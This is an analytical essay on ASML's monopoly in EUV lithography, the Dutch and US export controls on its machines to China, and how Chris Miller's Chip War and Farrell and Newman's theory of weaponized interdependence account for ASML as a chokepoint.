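# ASML as a Technological Chokepoint in Chris Miller's Chip War and the Theory of Weaponized Interdependence

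## ASML's machines and the limits on selling them to China

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which chip factories use to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. It is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chipmakers use to make nearly all of the most advanced processors, including those that train and run AI systems. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China because the Dutch government, under pressure from the United States, has withheld the necessary licence since 2019.

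ASML has become the standard example of a chokepoint, a supplier or network node that others cannot do without and that a state can stop them from using. The historian Chris Miller told the company's story in *Chip War* (2022). The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed a general theory of weaponized interdependence, or how states use chokepoints against one another, in a 2019 article and in the book *Underground Empire* (2023). Both accounts depend on what ASML's machines do and who may buy them.

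### Why the wavelength matters

A factory builds a chip from many patterned layers, one on top of another. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes a lithography machine as essentially a projector. It shines light through a mask that carries one layer's pattern, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the pattern again. Chemical steps turn the printed image into a physical structure, and the wafer returns to the machine for the next layer.

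Light spreads when it passes through a narrow opening, and long waves spread more than short ones, so a fine pattern blurs if the wavelength is too long for it. Engineers express the limit in a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, and ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25. A chipmaker can therefore print smaller features with a shorter wavelength, with optics that gather more light, or with process refinements that bring k1 closer to 0.25. Putting the published figures for the machines into the formula gives these limits:

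| Type of machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 36 nm |
| EUV, standard ("low-NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 10 nm |
| EUV, newest ("High-NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 6 nm |

Real machines fall somewhat short of the limit. ASML's *Light and lasers* puts the smallest feature at 193 nanometres' wavelength at 38 nanometres. (The names of chip generations, such as "7-nanometre" or "3-nanometre", are trade labels and no longer measure any particular feature.)

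Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography is the older method. Its light comes from a laser filled with argon and fluorine, and glass lenses focus it. The best DUV machines are called immersion machines because they have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the company developed this technique in 2003, and a numerical aperture above 1 was impossible without the water.

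Hardly any of this applies to EUV. Most materials absorb light of 13.5 nanometres, so ASML focuses it with mirrors instead of lenses, in a vacuum chamber. Each mirror has more than 100 layers of material and a surface smooth to less than an atom's thickness. According to *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026), each reflection still absorbs a substantial fraction of the light. The source must therefore be very strong. Inside it, a generator fires droplets of molten tin, about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across, at 70 metres per second. 50,000 times a second, a weak laser pulse flattens a droplet and a stronger one vaporizes it into a plasma that emits EUV light.

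### Printing one layer in several passes

A factory without EUV can still print lines closer together than a single DUV exposure allows. Suppose a layer consists of parallel lines, and one exposure can print them no closer than about 80 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre. The chipmaker can put every second line on one mask and the rest on another, then expose the wafer once with each. The lines on each mask are far enough apart to print, and the two exposures together produce the full layer. EEJournal (2014) explained that the difficulty is overlay, which means placing the second exposure in exactly the right position relative to the first. According to Cadence, which makes software for chip designers, two masks should reduce the spacing to 40 nanometres, but designers must allow 10 nanometres for misalignment and so get only 50.

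Factories can avoid that penalty by printing a temporary ridge, building thin walls along both its sides and then removing the ridge. This leaves two lines where there was one, without a second mask that could be misaligned. The method yields only unbroken rows of lines, so a further mask has to cut them into usable pieces. Factories can repeat the procedure to halve the spacing again.

These techniques, known in the industry as multiple patterning, make chips more expensive to produce. They require more masks, more process steps and more time on the lithography machine, according to SEMI's *Changes and challenges abound multi patterning lithography*. A machine that must expose a layer three times finishes roughly a third as many wafers in that step.

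Multiple patterning also tends to lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If, hypothetically, every pass succeeds on 99 percent of chips, then ten critical layers with one pass each leave about 90 percent of the chips intact, while ten layers with four passes each leave about 67 percent. Actual yields are trade secrets, and an experienced factory can improve them considerably. Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV* describes the industry's long experience with multiple patterning on immersion machines and mentions a partial saving, since a loosely spaced pattern needs less light per exposure. Chipmakers that can buy EUV machines nevertheless seem to prefer them. ASML (2026) told investors in July that memory chipmakers were increasingly replacing multiple patterning with single EUV exposures because these cost less.

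DUV can thus substitute for EUV, but it is expensive and becomes a worse substitute as features shrink. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has used it to produce chips of the 7-nanometre class. Washington therefore did not consider a ban on EUV sales alone to be enough.

### ASML's position in 2026

ASML makes "the world's only commercial extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) tools", according to a February 2026 Reuters report; Miller's book describes how its competitors dropped out. In immersion DUV it has one rival, the Japanese company Nikon, which sells far fewer machines. Other instruments can draw very fine patterns, for example by writing them point by point, but they are much too slow for mass production. *Writing with Near-Field* (2026), a review that is otherwise enthusiastic about such instruments, acknowledges that none of them can compete with EUV when making more than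 100 wafers an hour with about 100 billion transistors per chip.

An immersion DUV machine costs roughly €50 million, according to *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography*. Current standard EUV models start at about €170 million, and ASML wants to charge more for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools*. Published estimates for a High-NA machine range from about $380 million to $400 million.

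ASML ships few machines. In July, it expected to ship around 65 standard EUV systems and about 130 immersion DUV systems in 2026, with the immersion figure roughly the same as in 2025. High-NA machines are only beginning to enter production. ASML booked the sale of one in the second quarter, and Intel is using the technology for part of a processor line. ASML plans to raise its capacity for both standard EUV and immersion DUV by about 30 percent in 2027. Even so, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, which he attributed mainly to investment in AI. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), which reported his remarks, also gave the company's sales as €11.7 billion in the third quarter and an expected €44 billion to €45 billion for the year.

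ASML's July forecast puts China at around 20 percent of these sales, or close to €9 billion, none of it for EUV machines. The share was much larger in the third quarter of 2025, when Chinese customers took 42 percent of system sales, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. That figure excludes servicing and upgrades, so the two are not exactly comparable. The lower percentage is also a share of a much bigger total, and ASML described its Chinese business in 2026 as growing in line with the rest.

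### Export controls and how they reach a Dutch company

An export control forbids certain sales abroad or requires a government licence for them. ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands, so the Dutch government is the first to decide whether they can be exported. EUV equipment was already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement under which the Netherlands and about forty other states control exports of sensitive goods. Each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence for goods on the list.

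The United States controls exports from its own territory in the same way, but it also claims authority over some goods that never enter the country. A foreign seller needs a US licence if American parts make up more than a set share of a product's value, normally 25 percent for sales to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also requires licences for certain goods made abroad with US technology, even if they contain no American parts. In 2020, Washington used a version of this rule against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. A factory in Taiwan that made a Huawei-designed chip with American equipment then needed permission from the US Department of Commerce to deliver it. US law can also forbid American citizens and residents to assist certain foreign factories, wherever they work.

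### From the first refusal to the DUV rules, 2018 to 2024

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. According to a Reuters investigation published in January 2020, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but an audit found that American parts fell short of the 25 percent threshold for doing so. They then tried to persuade the Dutch government, holding several rounds of talks with Dutch officials and raising the subject again when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House on 18 July 2019. The licence lapsed that summer, the Dutch government did not renew it, and the machine stayed in the Netherlands. Farrell and Newman's "Weaponized Interdependence" appeared in the summer 2019 issue of *International Security*.

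The Biden administration kept to the policy after 2021. By July 2022, Bloomberg reported, American officials wanted the Dutch to stop sales of immersion DUV machines as well.

On 7 October 2022, three days after *Chip War* appeared, the US Department of Commerce issued the broadest American controls to that point on chip technology for China. The rules required licences for advanced AI chips, and new versions of the foreign direct product rule extended this requirement to chips made outside the United States. The rules also required licences for American equipment going to Chinese factories that made chips beyond set technical thresholds (for processors, roughly the 14- and 16-nanometre generations and anything finer), and barred Americans from supporting such factories without permission. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rules. It concluded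 that they did not affect its shipments of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, and expected only a limited direct effect on its sales. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers remained free to take the business that their American competitors had lost.

The United States therefore needed its allies, and on 27 January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington on limiting exports of chipmaking equipment. The three governments published no text, so the terms have to be inferred from what each did next. In a letter to parliament on 8 March, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Netherlands would control exports of some DUV machines for national security reasons. The letter did not name China or ASML. Japan's export controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July.

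The Dutch regulation took effect on 1 September 2023. It required a licence to export ASML's more capable immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and its successors. The criterion was overlay, and the regulation covered machines that could align one exposure with another to within 1.5 nanometres. Multiple patterning depends on this ability. *Underground Empire* was published on 12 September.

Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, remained outside the Dutch rule. The United States restricted them on its own in October 2023. It cut the permitted share of American content to zero for machines of this class bound for advanced Chinese factories, so a single American part was enough to require a US licence, unless the exporting country controlled the machines itself. On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for newer models, affecting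 a small number of Chinese customers.

On 7 September 2024 the Netherlands extended its licensing to the two older models. ASML then had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for permission to ship them, and it expected no effect on its financial results. The change arguably did more to restore Dutch authority over Dutch machines than to reduce sales. ASML could still export with a licence, and heise online still listed a version of the NXT:1980i among the systems it could sell to China in late 2025.

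In December 2024 the United States issued a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with their own controls. Some members of Congress consider those controls too weak, and the MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, would press allies to match US limits or face unilateral US restrictions.

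## Chris Miller's account of ASML in Chip War

Chris Miller teaches at Tufts University, and his earlier books are about Russia and the Soviet economy. *Chip War* tells the history of the semiconductor industry, from the first transistors to 2022, as a struggle between states for military and economic power. The book won the *Financial Times* business book award for 2022 and sold widely. Only a few of its more than fifty chapters cover ASML, but the company is Miller's most extreme example of his general claim that computing power has become as important as oil and that far fewer companies supply it.

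In the introduction to *Chip War*, Miller writes that factories in Taiwan make the chips that provide 37 percent of the world's new computing power each year, two Korean companies make 44 percent of the world's memory chips, and ASML builds 100 percent of the EUV machines. He writes that OPEC's 40 percent share of world oil production "looks unimpressive by comparison".

A country that loses its oil supply feels the loss within weeks, whereas a chipmaker that cannot buy another EUV machine can keep using the ones it has, provided ASML keeps servicing them. Miller is interested in a different contrast, which is that an oil importer can usually find another seller, while a chipmaker can buy EUV machines only from ASML.

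### How ASML became the only supplier

According to Miller, the decisive early money came from Intel. In 1992 Intel's head of research, John Carruthers, asked the chief executive, Andy Grove, for $200 million to work on EUV. Grove agreed, although nobody knew whether the technology could print chips. Much of the underlying science came from US government laboratories. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers that science in more detail. When the Department of Energy stopped funding the work, an Intel-led consortium, EUV LLC, took over and committed $250 million to three national laboratories in 1997.

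Intel did not make lithography machines, so it needed a company that could turn the research into a product. Nikon and Canon led the market, but after a decade of trade conflict with Japan, Washington would not let them license the results. ASML was Dutch, and both sides regarded the Netherlands as neutral. ASML joined the consortium in 1999, at Intel's urging and over the objections of some American officials. Two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography machines.

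ASML's Japanese competitors then gave up on EUV as development costs kept rising, Canon by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. According to VerWey, suppliers had quoted $15 million to $20 million per machine in 2001, but the first pre-production system, which ASML shipped to Samsung in 2010, cost $120 million. ASML was short of cash, and in 2012 its three most important customers bought shares and paid for part of its research. Intel committed about $4 billion, and Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC about $1 billion each. Miller stresses that they invested years before ASML had a machine that worked well enough for production. They had little choice, since their plans for smaller transistors depended on such a machine.

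Miller devotes most of his chapter on EUV to the suppliers. Cymer, a company in San Diego, found that the best way to produce the light was to hit droplets of tin with a laser, but no existing laser was powerful enough. In 2005 its engineers approached Trumpf, a German company that made lasers for cutting metal. A carbon dioxide laser turns about 80 percent of its energy into heat, which Trumpf removed with fans that spun a thousand times a second and floated on magnets, because ordinary bearings would have worn out. The tin also reflected light back towards the laser, and the beam had to leave through windows of very pure industrial diamond, which Trumpf developed with other companies. The work took ten years, and each finished laser had 457,329 parts. Zeiss, another German company, made the mirrors. Zeiss said that if one of them were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a tenth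 of a millimetre high.

Frits van Houts, the executive who ran ASML's EUV business, estimated that the company made only about 15 percent of an EUV machine's components itself. It bought the rest from several thousand companies. The most important parts had no second source, so a failure at one supplier could stop the whole project. Miller therefore considers ASML's management of its suppliers more important than any single component. According to *Chip War*, Peter Wennink, later ASML's chief executive, told one supplier, "If you don't behave, we're going to buy you." ASML did buy one supplier, Cymer, announcing the deal in 2012 and completing it in 2013.

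A company that wanted to compete with ASML would therefore need its own equivalents of Cymer, Trumpf and Zeiss, each of which spent years on problems that no other customer had asked it to solve.

### How Dutch the machines are

Miller concludes that ASML's EUV machines "weren't really Dutch" and that no single country can claim them as its own. ASML largely assembles them in the Netherlands, but the light source comes from California and the laser and mirrors come from Germany. The German companies also use some American equipment.

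Miller draws the political conclusion in a later part of the book, on the American campaign against Huawei. He argues that the United States kept control over chipmaking even as most of the factories moved to Asia, because a handful of companies, many of them American, came to dominate each of the essential tools. Nearly every chip designer uses software from at least one of three firms based in the United States. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machinery that has few substitutes outside Japan. ASML also depends on the United States, because it cannot build an EUV machine without its subsidiary in San Diego. Miller quotes a former American official who used Farrell and Newman's phrase "weaponized interdependence" to describe the resulting power.

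American parts gave Washington less legal control than this suggests. When ASML joined EUV LLC, it promised that 55 percent of the components in its commercial EUV machines would come from American suppliers, and VerWey concludes that this guaranteed enough American content to bring the machines under US export rules. But the audit that Reuters described in 2020 found that American parts were below the 25 percent threshold. The two percentages may measure different things, such as the number of components and their value, or ASML may not have kept its promise. Miller is right that ASML depends on the United States, and American officials could in principle have stopped Cymer's shipments from San Diego instead of persuading the Dutch government. But the American chip industry also depends on ASML, and stopping the shipments would have deprived Intel, Samsung and TSMC of their machines too.

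Historians also differ over who deserves the credit for EUV. VerWey gives the Americans most of the credit for the early science. Hiroo Kinoshita, the Japanese engineer who first proposed the method for chips in the 1980s, later named about 300 people who had made important contributions by 1996, about 225 of them in the United States, 45 in Japan and 30 in Europe. VerWey's study is not a fully independent check on *Chip War*. He thanks Miller for his comments, and CSET says Miller's chapter on EUV best makes the point that a Dutch company commercialized an American invention.

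Two Dutch journalists put more weight on ASML's own engineers. René Raaijmakers's *ASML's Architects* (2018) deals mainly with the years before EUV and traces the company to the research laboratory of Philips, the Dutch electronics group. Philips had built lithography machines in the 1970s with little commercial success and put the business into a joint venture in 1984. Marc Hijink's *Focus* (2024) follows the company into the dispute over exports to China and gives a large role to Martin van den Brink, its long-serving head of technology. These books help explain why ASML, of all the companies with access to the American research, was able to use it. Infineon and Motorola were also members of EUV LLC, but neither knew how to build a lithography machine.

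Miller acknowledges that luck mattered at several points. Philips was a founding shareholder of TSMC, so TSMC was a natural early customer for ASML. After a fire damaged TSMC's factory in 1989, TSMC ordered more machines from ASML, and its insurance paid for them. Luck played a larger part later. In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV last of the four candidates to succeed DUV, and at a conference in 2005 one speaker predicted that nobody would ever make money with it. Nikon had put much of its effort into a method that used electrons instead of light, which it abandoned in 2005. Meanwhile, engineers kept finding ways to make smaller features with DUV, so the industry could wait for ASML to solve its problems with EUV.

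Intel, which had paid for so much of this, gained little at first. Samsung and TSMC brought out the first products with EUV-made chips in 2019, while Intel was struggling with its own manufacturing. According to VerWey, Intel started using EUV in 2023. The American government did not plan the outcome. It set conditions for ASML's entry because of political pressure to keep publicly funded technology and related jobs in the United States. Those conditions only later looked like an attempt to control who could make advanced chips.

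### Flamm's objections

Reviewers praised *Chip War* for making a technical history readable. Kenneth Flamm, an economist who has studied the industry for decades, agreed that it was engaging but found it weak as economic history. His main objection is that Miller neglects the economics of concentration (Flamm, 2024). In 1965 the United States alone had 17 makers of integrated circuits, and a leading production line cost about $1 million. By 2001 roughly three dozen companies worldwide were making leading-edge chips, in factories that cost $2 billion. Flamm counts three such companies today, with factories that cost about $15 billion. He writes that this trend "goes unnoticed" in the book.

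Miller reports that dozens of companies once made DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and that three large ones remain. He also describes how GlobalFoundries, a US-based chipmaker, stopped developing the most advanced processors in 2018. It had spent $1.5 billion developing a process based on EUV and had already begun to install the machines, but it was too small to earn the money back. Its decision left three companies developing the most advanced processors.

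Flamm is more convincing when he says that Miller does not explain the trend. Economists have long known that the cost of making a chip falls as a company's total past output rises, because its engineers learn from each batch. Early entrants therefore keep an advantage over later ones, even if the later ones copy the design. The same reasoning seems to apply to lithography machines. ASML sells a few dozen EUV systems a year to a handful of customers, so a second supplier would have to recover an enormous development cost from perhaps half of a small market, with machines that were less reliable at first. *Chip War* explains how hard it was to build the first EUV machine but says much less about why nobody would fund a second kind. The difference between technical and economic barriers matters for China, because its government may be willing to bear losses that drove Nikon out.

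Flamm also finds a contradiction. Miller thinks others have overstated how much Western export controls slowed the Soviet Union, yet he calls controls on China "a devastatingly powerful weapon". Flamm says the reader "is left wondering what changed".

Miller never directly compares the Soviet and Chinese cases, but his book suggests why export controls mattered more in the Chinese one. He blames the Soviet failure mainly on a policy of copying American chips, which improved so quickly that even a perfect copy was already obsolete. The Soviet industry would have stayed behind even without controls. By the 2010s, chipmaking equipment had become far more complex and came from far fewer companies, so a refusal to sell could stop a factory outright. Miller's example is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip company that American prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets. The United States cut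 it off from American equipment in 2018, and within months it had stopped production.

The Soviet case also limits this reply. Flamm cites declassified CIA estimates that the Soviet Union obtained enough foreign equipment for its military needs, at very high cost, while its civilian industry went short. Equipment controls may therefore hurt mass production much more than the production of small batches of chips for weapons. Large AI systems need very large numbers of advanced chips, so their needs are closer to those of Soviet civilian industry than to those of the Soviet military.

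### Whether China can copy an EUV machine

Towards the end of the book, Miller considers what China would need to build its own EUV machine. Even if Chinese spies have already stolen the designs, he writes, they would need a doctorate in optics or lasers to understand them, and would still lack the three decades of experience of the engineers who developed the technology. He thinks China might succeed in a decade, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. By then its machine would be out of date, because ASML would be selling newer High-NA machines, which Miller expected in the mid-2020s.

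A decade from the book's publication is 2032. The most important evidence so far is Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025), which relied mainly on two people with knowledge of a secret project in Shenzhen. According to them, a team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and its optics were far behind Zeiss's. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

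Reuters presented this as years ahead of what analysts had expected, but it is not ahead of Miller's forecast, since 2030 falls within his decade. A first working chip is also still a long way from a machine that a factory can use. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001, 18 years before the first commercial chips. At the same pace, China would produce commercial chips in 2043, and at twice the pace in 2034. China may well be faster than ASML was, since it has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV works, as Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, pointed out.

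Others doubted that the machine deserved so much attention. Van Gerven (2025), in *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, thought that even calling it a "prototype" was generous. In *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that Beijing had overstated such advances before and considered China's access to older lithography machines a more serious problem.

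The news of 2026 has not changed this picture much. In August, a review of Chinese toolmakers, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), still described an EUV prototype that had made no chips. On 9 October, WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that the Huawei executive Richard Yu had confirmed China's work on EUV. A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, then showed a 15-watt light source with, by the company's own account, 90 percent Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put mass production three to five years away. ASML's sources had to reach about 250 watts before chipmakers could use them economically, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China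 could develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. If they are right, Miller's forecast is too optimistic about China. They also suspected that the publicity was meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless.

China's record with the older technology also suggests slow progress. Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began limited production of its own immersion DUV machines only in 2026, more than two decades after ASML developed the technique. According to James, China produces five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Chinese companies have done much better with other chipmaking tools, such as those that etch wafers or deposit thin layers on them.

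In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), and the US government had published no evidence by late July. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in 40 containers and is normally looked after by ASML's own staff in the customer's factory, so smuggling a whole one would be difficult. Individual parts are easier to smuggle, as the reports from Shenzhen show.

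The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli and two co-authors (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that even a complete machine would not be enough. They write that the hardest task is to keep each part within its tolerances while the others produce heat, vibration and contamination. Engineers learn to do this through years of tests and failures, and much of what they learn never appears in a design document. One ASML support engineer felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose before it could burst and stop the machine. ASML has about 10,000 of these engineers, who train for nearly a year before they work unsupervised. A Chinese copy would also need light-sensitive coatings, mask materials and inspection tools that a few foreign companies, most of them Japanese, make to suit ASML's machines.

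This is a more developed form of Miller's argument, and the Shenzhen project tests its weakest point. Miller imagined a spy with stolen files but no experience, whereas China hired people who had the experience, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000. Reuters' sources said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without them. Gilli and colleagues reply that no individual knows more than a fraction of what the whole system requires. They are probably right about a commercial machine, though a few dozen well-chosen veterans could still save China years on the light source or the optics. Gilli and colleagues also mention that Chinese researchers are working on EUV light from particle accelerators, an approach that avoids copying ASML and would make little use of its long experience with tin droplets.

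Export controls may have strengthened China's effort, though Miller rejects the idea that they caused it. In Noahpinion's interview *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, he said that Chinese leaders had been trying to end their reliance on American technology since at least 2014. That is true of the general policy, but the recruitment drive that Reuters described began in 2019, the year the Dutch government let ASML's licence lapse. *Chip War* concedes that American pressure may bring Chinese chipmakers more state support than they would otherwise get.

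Two weeks before the Reuters report, Miller told a US Senate subcommittee that he still saw little evidence that Chinese chip production was close to catching up. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Miller, 2025), his testimony, cited median estimates that in 2026 and 2027 China would have less than 5 percent of the West's capacity for chips finer than the 7-nanometre class. It did not discuss EUV.

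The rest of his forecast is harder to judge. Nobody has published a reliable figure for China's spending on EUV. As for obsolescence, High-NA machines are entering production roughly when Miller expected, so a Chinese equivalent of a standard EUV machine would indeed be a generation behind. But chipmakers still rely mainly on standard EUV, and with a reliable machine of that kind in 2032, China could make chips it can now produce only at great expense or not at all.

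## Farrell and Newman's theory and how well it fits ASML

Miller explains how one company came to make a machine that no other company can. Farrell and Newman ask when a state can use such a position against another state. Their 2019 article hardly mentions chips. Its two case studies are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. ASML has since become a standard illustration of the theory, though it fits only partly.

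### The 2019 argument

Farrell and Newman think that globalization makes states' dependence on one another more unequal over time. They were arguing against a liberal view associated with the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. It holds that trade and communication make states depend on one another in so many ways that coercion is rarely worthwhile, and that the remaining imbalances shrink. Farrell and Newman describe a network as a set of nodes, such as banks or companies, connected by ties. A hub is a node with far more ties than the rest.

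Hubs emerge for ordinary commercial reasons. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. Some services become more useful as more people join them. Large producers often have lower costs, and central companies learn from their many contacts. Once a hub exists, its users find it hard to leave unless many others leave too.

A state can exploit a hub in two ways. The panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everyone, is the power to gather information from what passes through the hub. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from the hub. For either one, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that can compel the hub to comply.

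SWIFT shows both effects. It is based near Brussels, and by 2016 it connected about 11,000 financial institutions. In 1992, it refused to give an international anti-money-laundering body access to its records. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded data under subpoena, and SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. In 2012, the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Iran then made reconnection a priority in the negotiations over its nuclear programme.

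With the internet, the United States used only the panopticon effect. American agencies collected vast amounts of data from companies and cables on US territory, but Washington rarely cut anyone off. It had few legal means of making internet companies do so, and it believed that an open internet served American interests.

The theory does not cover every market. Farrell and Newman's counterexample is oil, which has too many sellers for anyone to control the trade from a single point.

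### What the book and the 2025 essay add

*Underground Empire* (Farrell and Newman, 2023) retells this history for general readers and extends it to the American campaign against Huawei. Farrell and Newman argue that US officials built up their power in response to one emergency after another, without seeing where it would lead. Miller endorsed the book on its cover.

The book's introduction lists chip supply chains as a tool of coercion, alongside cables and payment systems, but does not mention ASML. It attributes American power over chips to design and intellectual property, which stayed in the United States when production moved to Asia. This account explains the Huawei case better than it explains a Dutch company's monopoly on machines.

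As a remedy, Farrell and Newman want Washington to let other countries protect themselves and to agree with its rivals on limits, as it did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. They also suggest using the same tools against tax havens and large polluters.

Their 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, "The Weaponized World Economy", is gloomier. They argue that the United States no longer has these weapons to itself, since China has built an export-control system partly on the American model. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has weakened the agencies Washington needs to use its own power well. Europe has economic strength but lacks institutions that can use it quickly, and ASML is probably the best example of that problem.

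### A hub and a sole supplier

Suppose ten banks want to pay one another. Linking every pair directly would take 45 connections, but linking each bank to a hub would take only ten. If a government makes the hub expel one bank, that bank loses all nine partners at once. The hub can also record the payments between any two members. A rival hub would struggle to get started because a bank that moved to it alone could reach nobody, and if five banks moved together, each of the ten could reach only four others.

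Suppose one company sells machines to five factories of equal size. A government that blocks a sale to one factory deprives it of a machine, but that factory can still trade with everyone else. The supplier knows about its own customers but little about their dealings with each other. If a second supplier appeared, any factory could switch to it without waiting for the others to do the same. The first supplier would lose a fifth of its sales with each customer that left, whereas losing one bank would barely affect SWIFT.

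ASML is much closer to a supplier than to a hub. Its customers stay because nobody else sells EUV machines, and the cost of developing the machines keeps rivals out. Farrell and Newman include learning and economies of scale among the causes of inequality, so their theory can account for the monopoly. But they distinguish network power from the older idea of bilateral dependence, in which one state needs a good from another and has no substitute. China's need for EUV machines looks a lot like bilateral dependence.

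Bilateral dependence cannot explain everything, though, because the United States did the most to stop the sales and was neither the buyer's country nor the seller's. ASML's few customers also make chips for almost every electronics company in the world, so a decision about its machines affects many firms that have never dealt with ASML. And because the machines need spare parts and maintenance for decades, a factory that already owns them depends on a continuing service that a government can interrupt, much as a bank depends on SWIFT.

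### Who has authority over ASML

The Netherlands has jurisdiction over ASML's factory and exports, and it has the necessary institutions. Bradford, Li and Waxman explain in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the European Union can require licences for sensitive exports, but national governments issue them. National governments can also add items to the control list for reasons of public security. The Dutch government used this power for its 2023 DUV rules, and the EU, which had little part in the decision, did not dispute it.

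The Netherlands had no strategy of its own for using the chokepoint. The pressure came from Washington, which had a strategy but, in 2019, no clear legal authority over the machines. Farrell and Newman wrote that where control over hubs is spread across several states, those states may have to cooperate, and they thought the United States would have struggled to disconnect Iran in 2012 against united European opposition. The January 2023 agreement between Washington, The Hague and Tokyo fits that expectation well.

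SWIFT is also a less reassuring precedent for the Dutch. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and wanted Iranian banks disconnected again. The EU objected, but SWIFT suspended the banks anyway under threat of American sanctions. Washington can put similar pressure on ASML through the light sources made in San Diego and the foreign direct product rule, but doing so would do more damage to American companies.

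### What ASML can see

ASML's engineers work inside its customers' factories. They know where the machines are, how they are configured and how often they fail, so they could probably estimate how much a factory produces. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan.

ASML's knowledge of its customers and machines produces a weak panopticon effect. SWIFT had records of payments between third parties, which the US Treasury could search for people it had never heard of. ASML mostly learns about customers it already knows. The information also belongs to a Dutch company that has promised its customers confidentiality, so a government would have to demand it. When Lutnick suggested in June 2026 that an EUV machine had reached China, ASML could deny this because of what it knew about its own machines, but Lutnick had evidently not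 considered that knowledge conclusive. ASML also knows much less about equipment sold through intermediaries, which is how the Shenzhen project obtained some of its parts.

For ASML, the chokepoint and panopticon effects work against each other. If a government forbids ASML to service machines in China, it strengthens the chokepoint but also removes the staff who could have reported how the machines were being used.

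### What critics say the theory leaves out

Some scholars think Farrell and Newman pay too little attention to companies. Lars Gjesvik's *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence* (2023) argues that a state's power over a network depends on the firms that own it, whose interests may differ from the state's. Ling Chen and Miles Evers's *Wars without Gun Smoke* (2023) argues that the most profitable companies in a dominant power tend to resist economic measures against a rising one, because they have the most to lose. ASML's behaviour supports this criticism. It lobbied against broader controls and kept shipping whatever the rules allowed while Chinese customers stocked up. Those customers accounted for 49 percent of its system sales in the first half of 2024.

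Farrell and Newman could reply that SWIFT resisted too, for about a decade, and then gave in. A company can delay a government that has jurisdiction over it but can seldom refuse for good. That seems right for EUV, where ASML has obeyed the Dutch government since 2019. The argument is less persuasive for DUV, where the delay let Chinese factories install machines they will use for many years.

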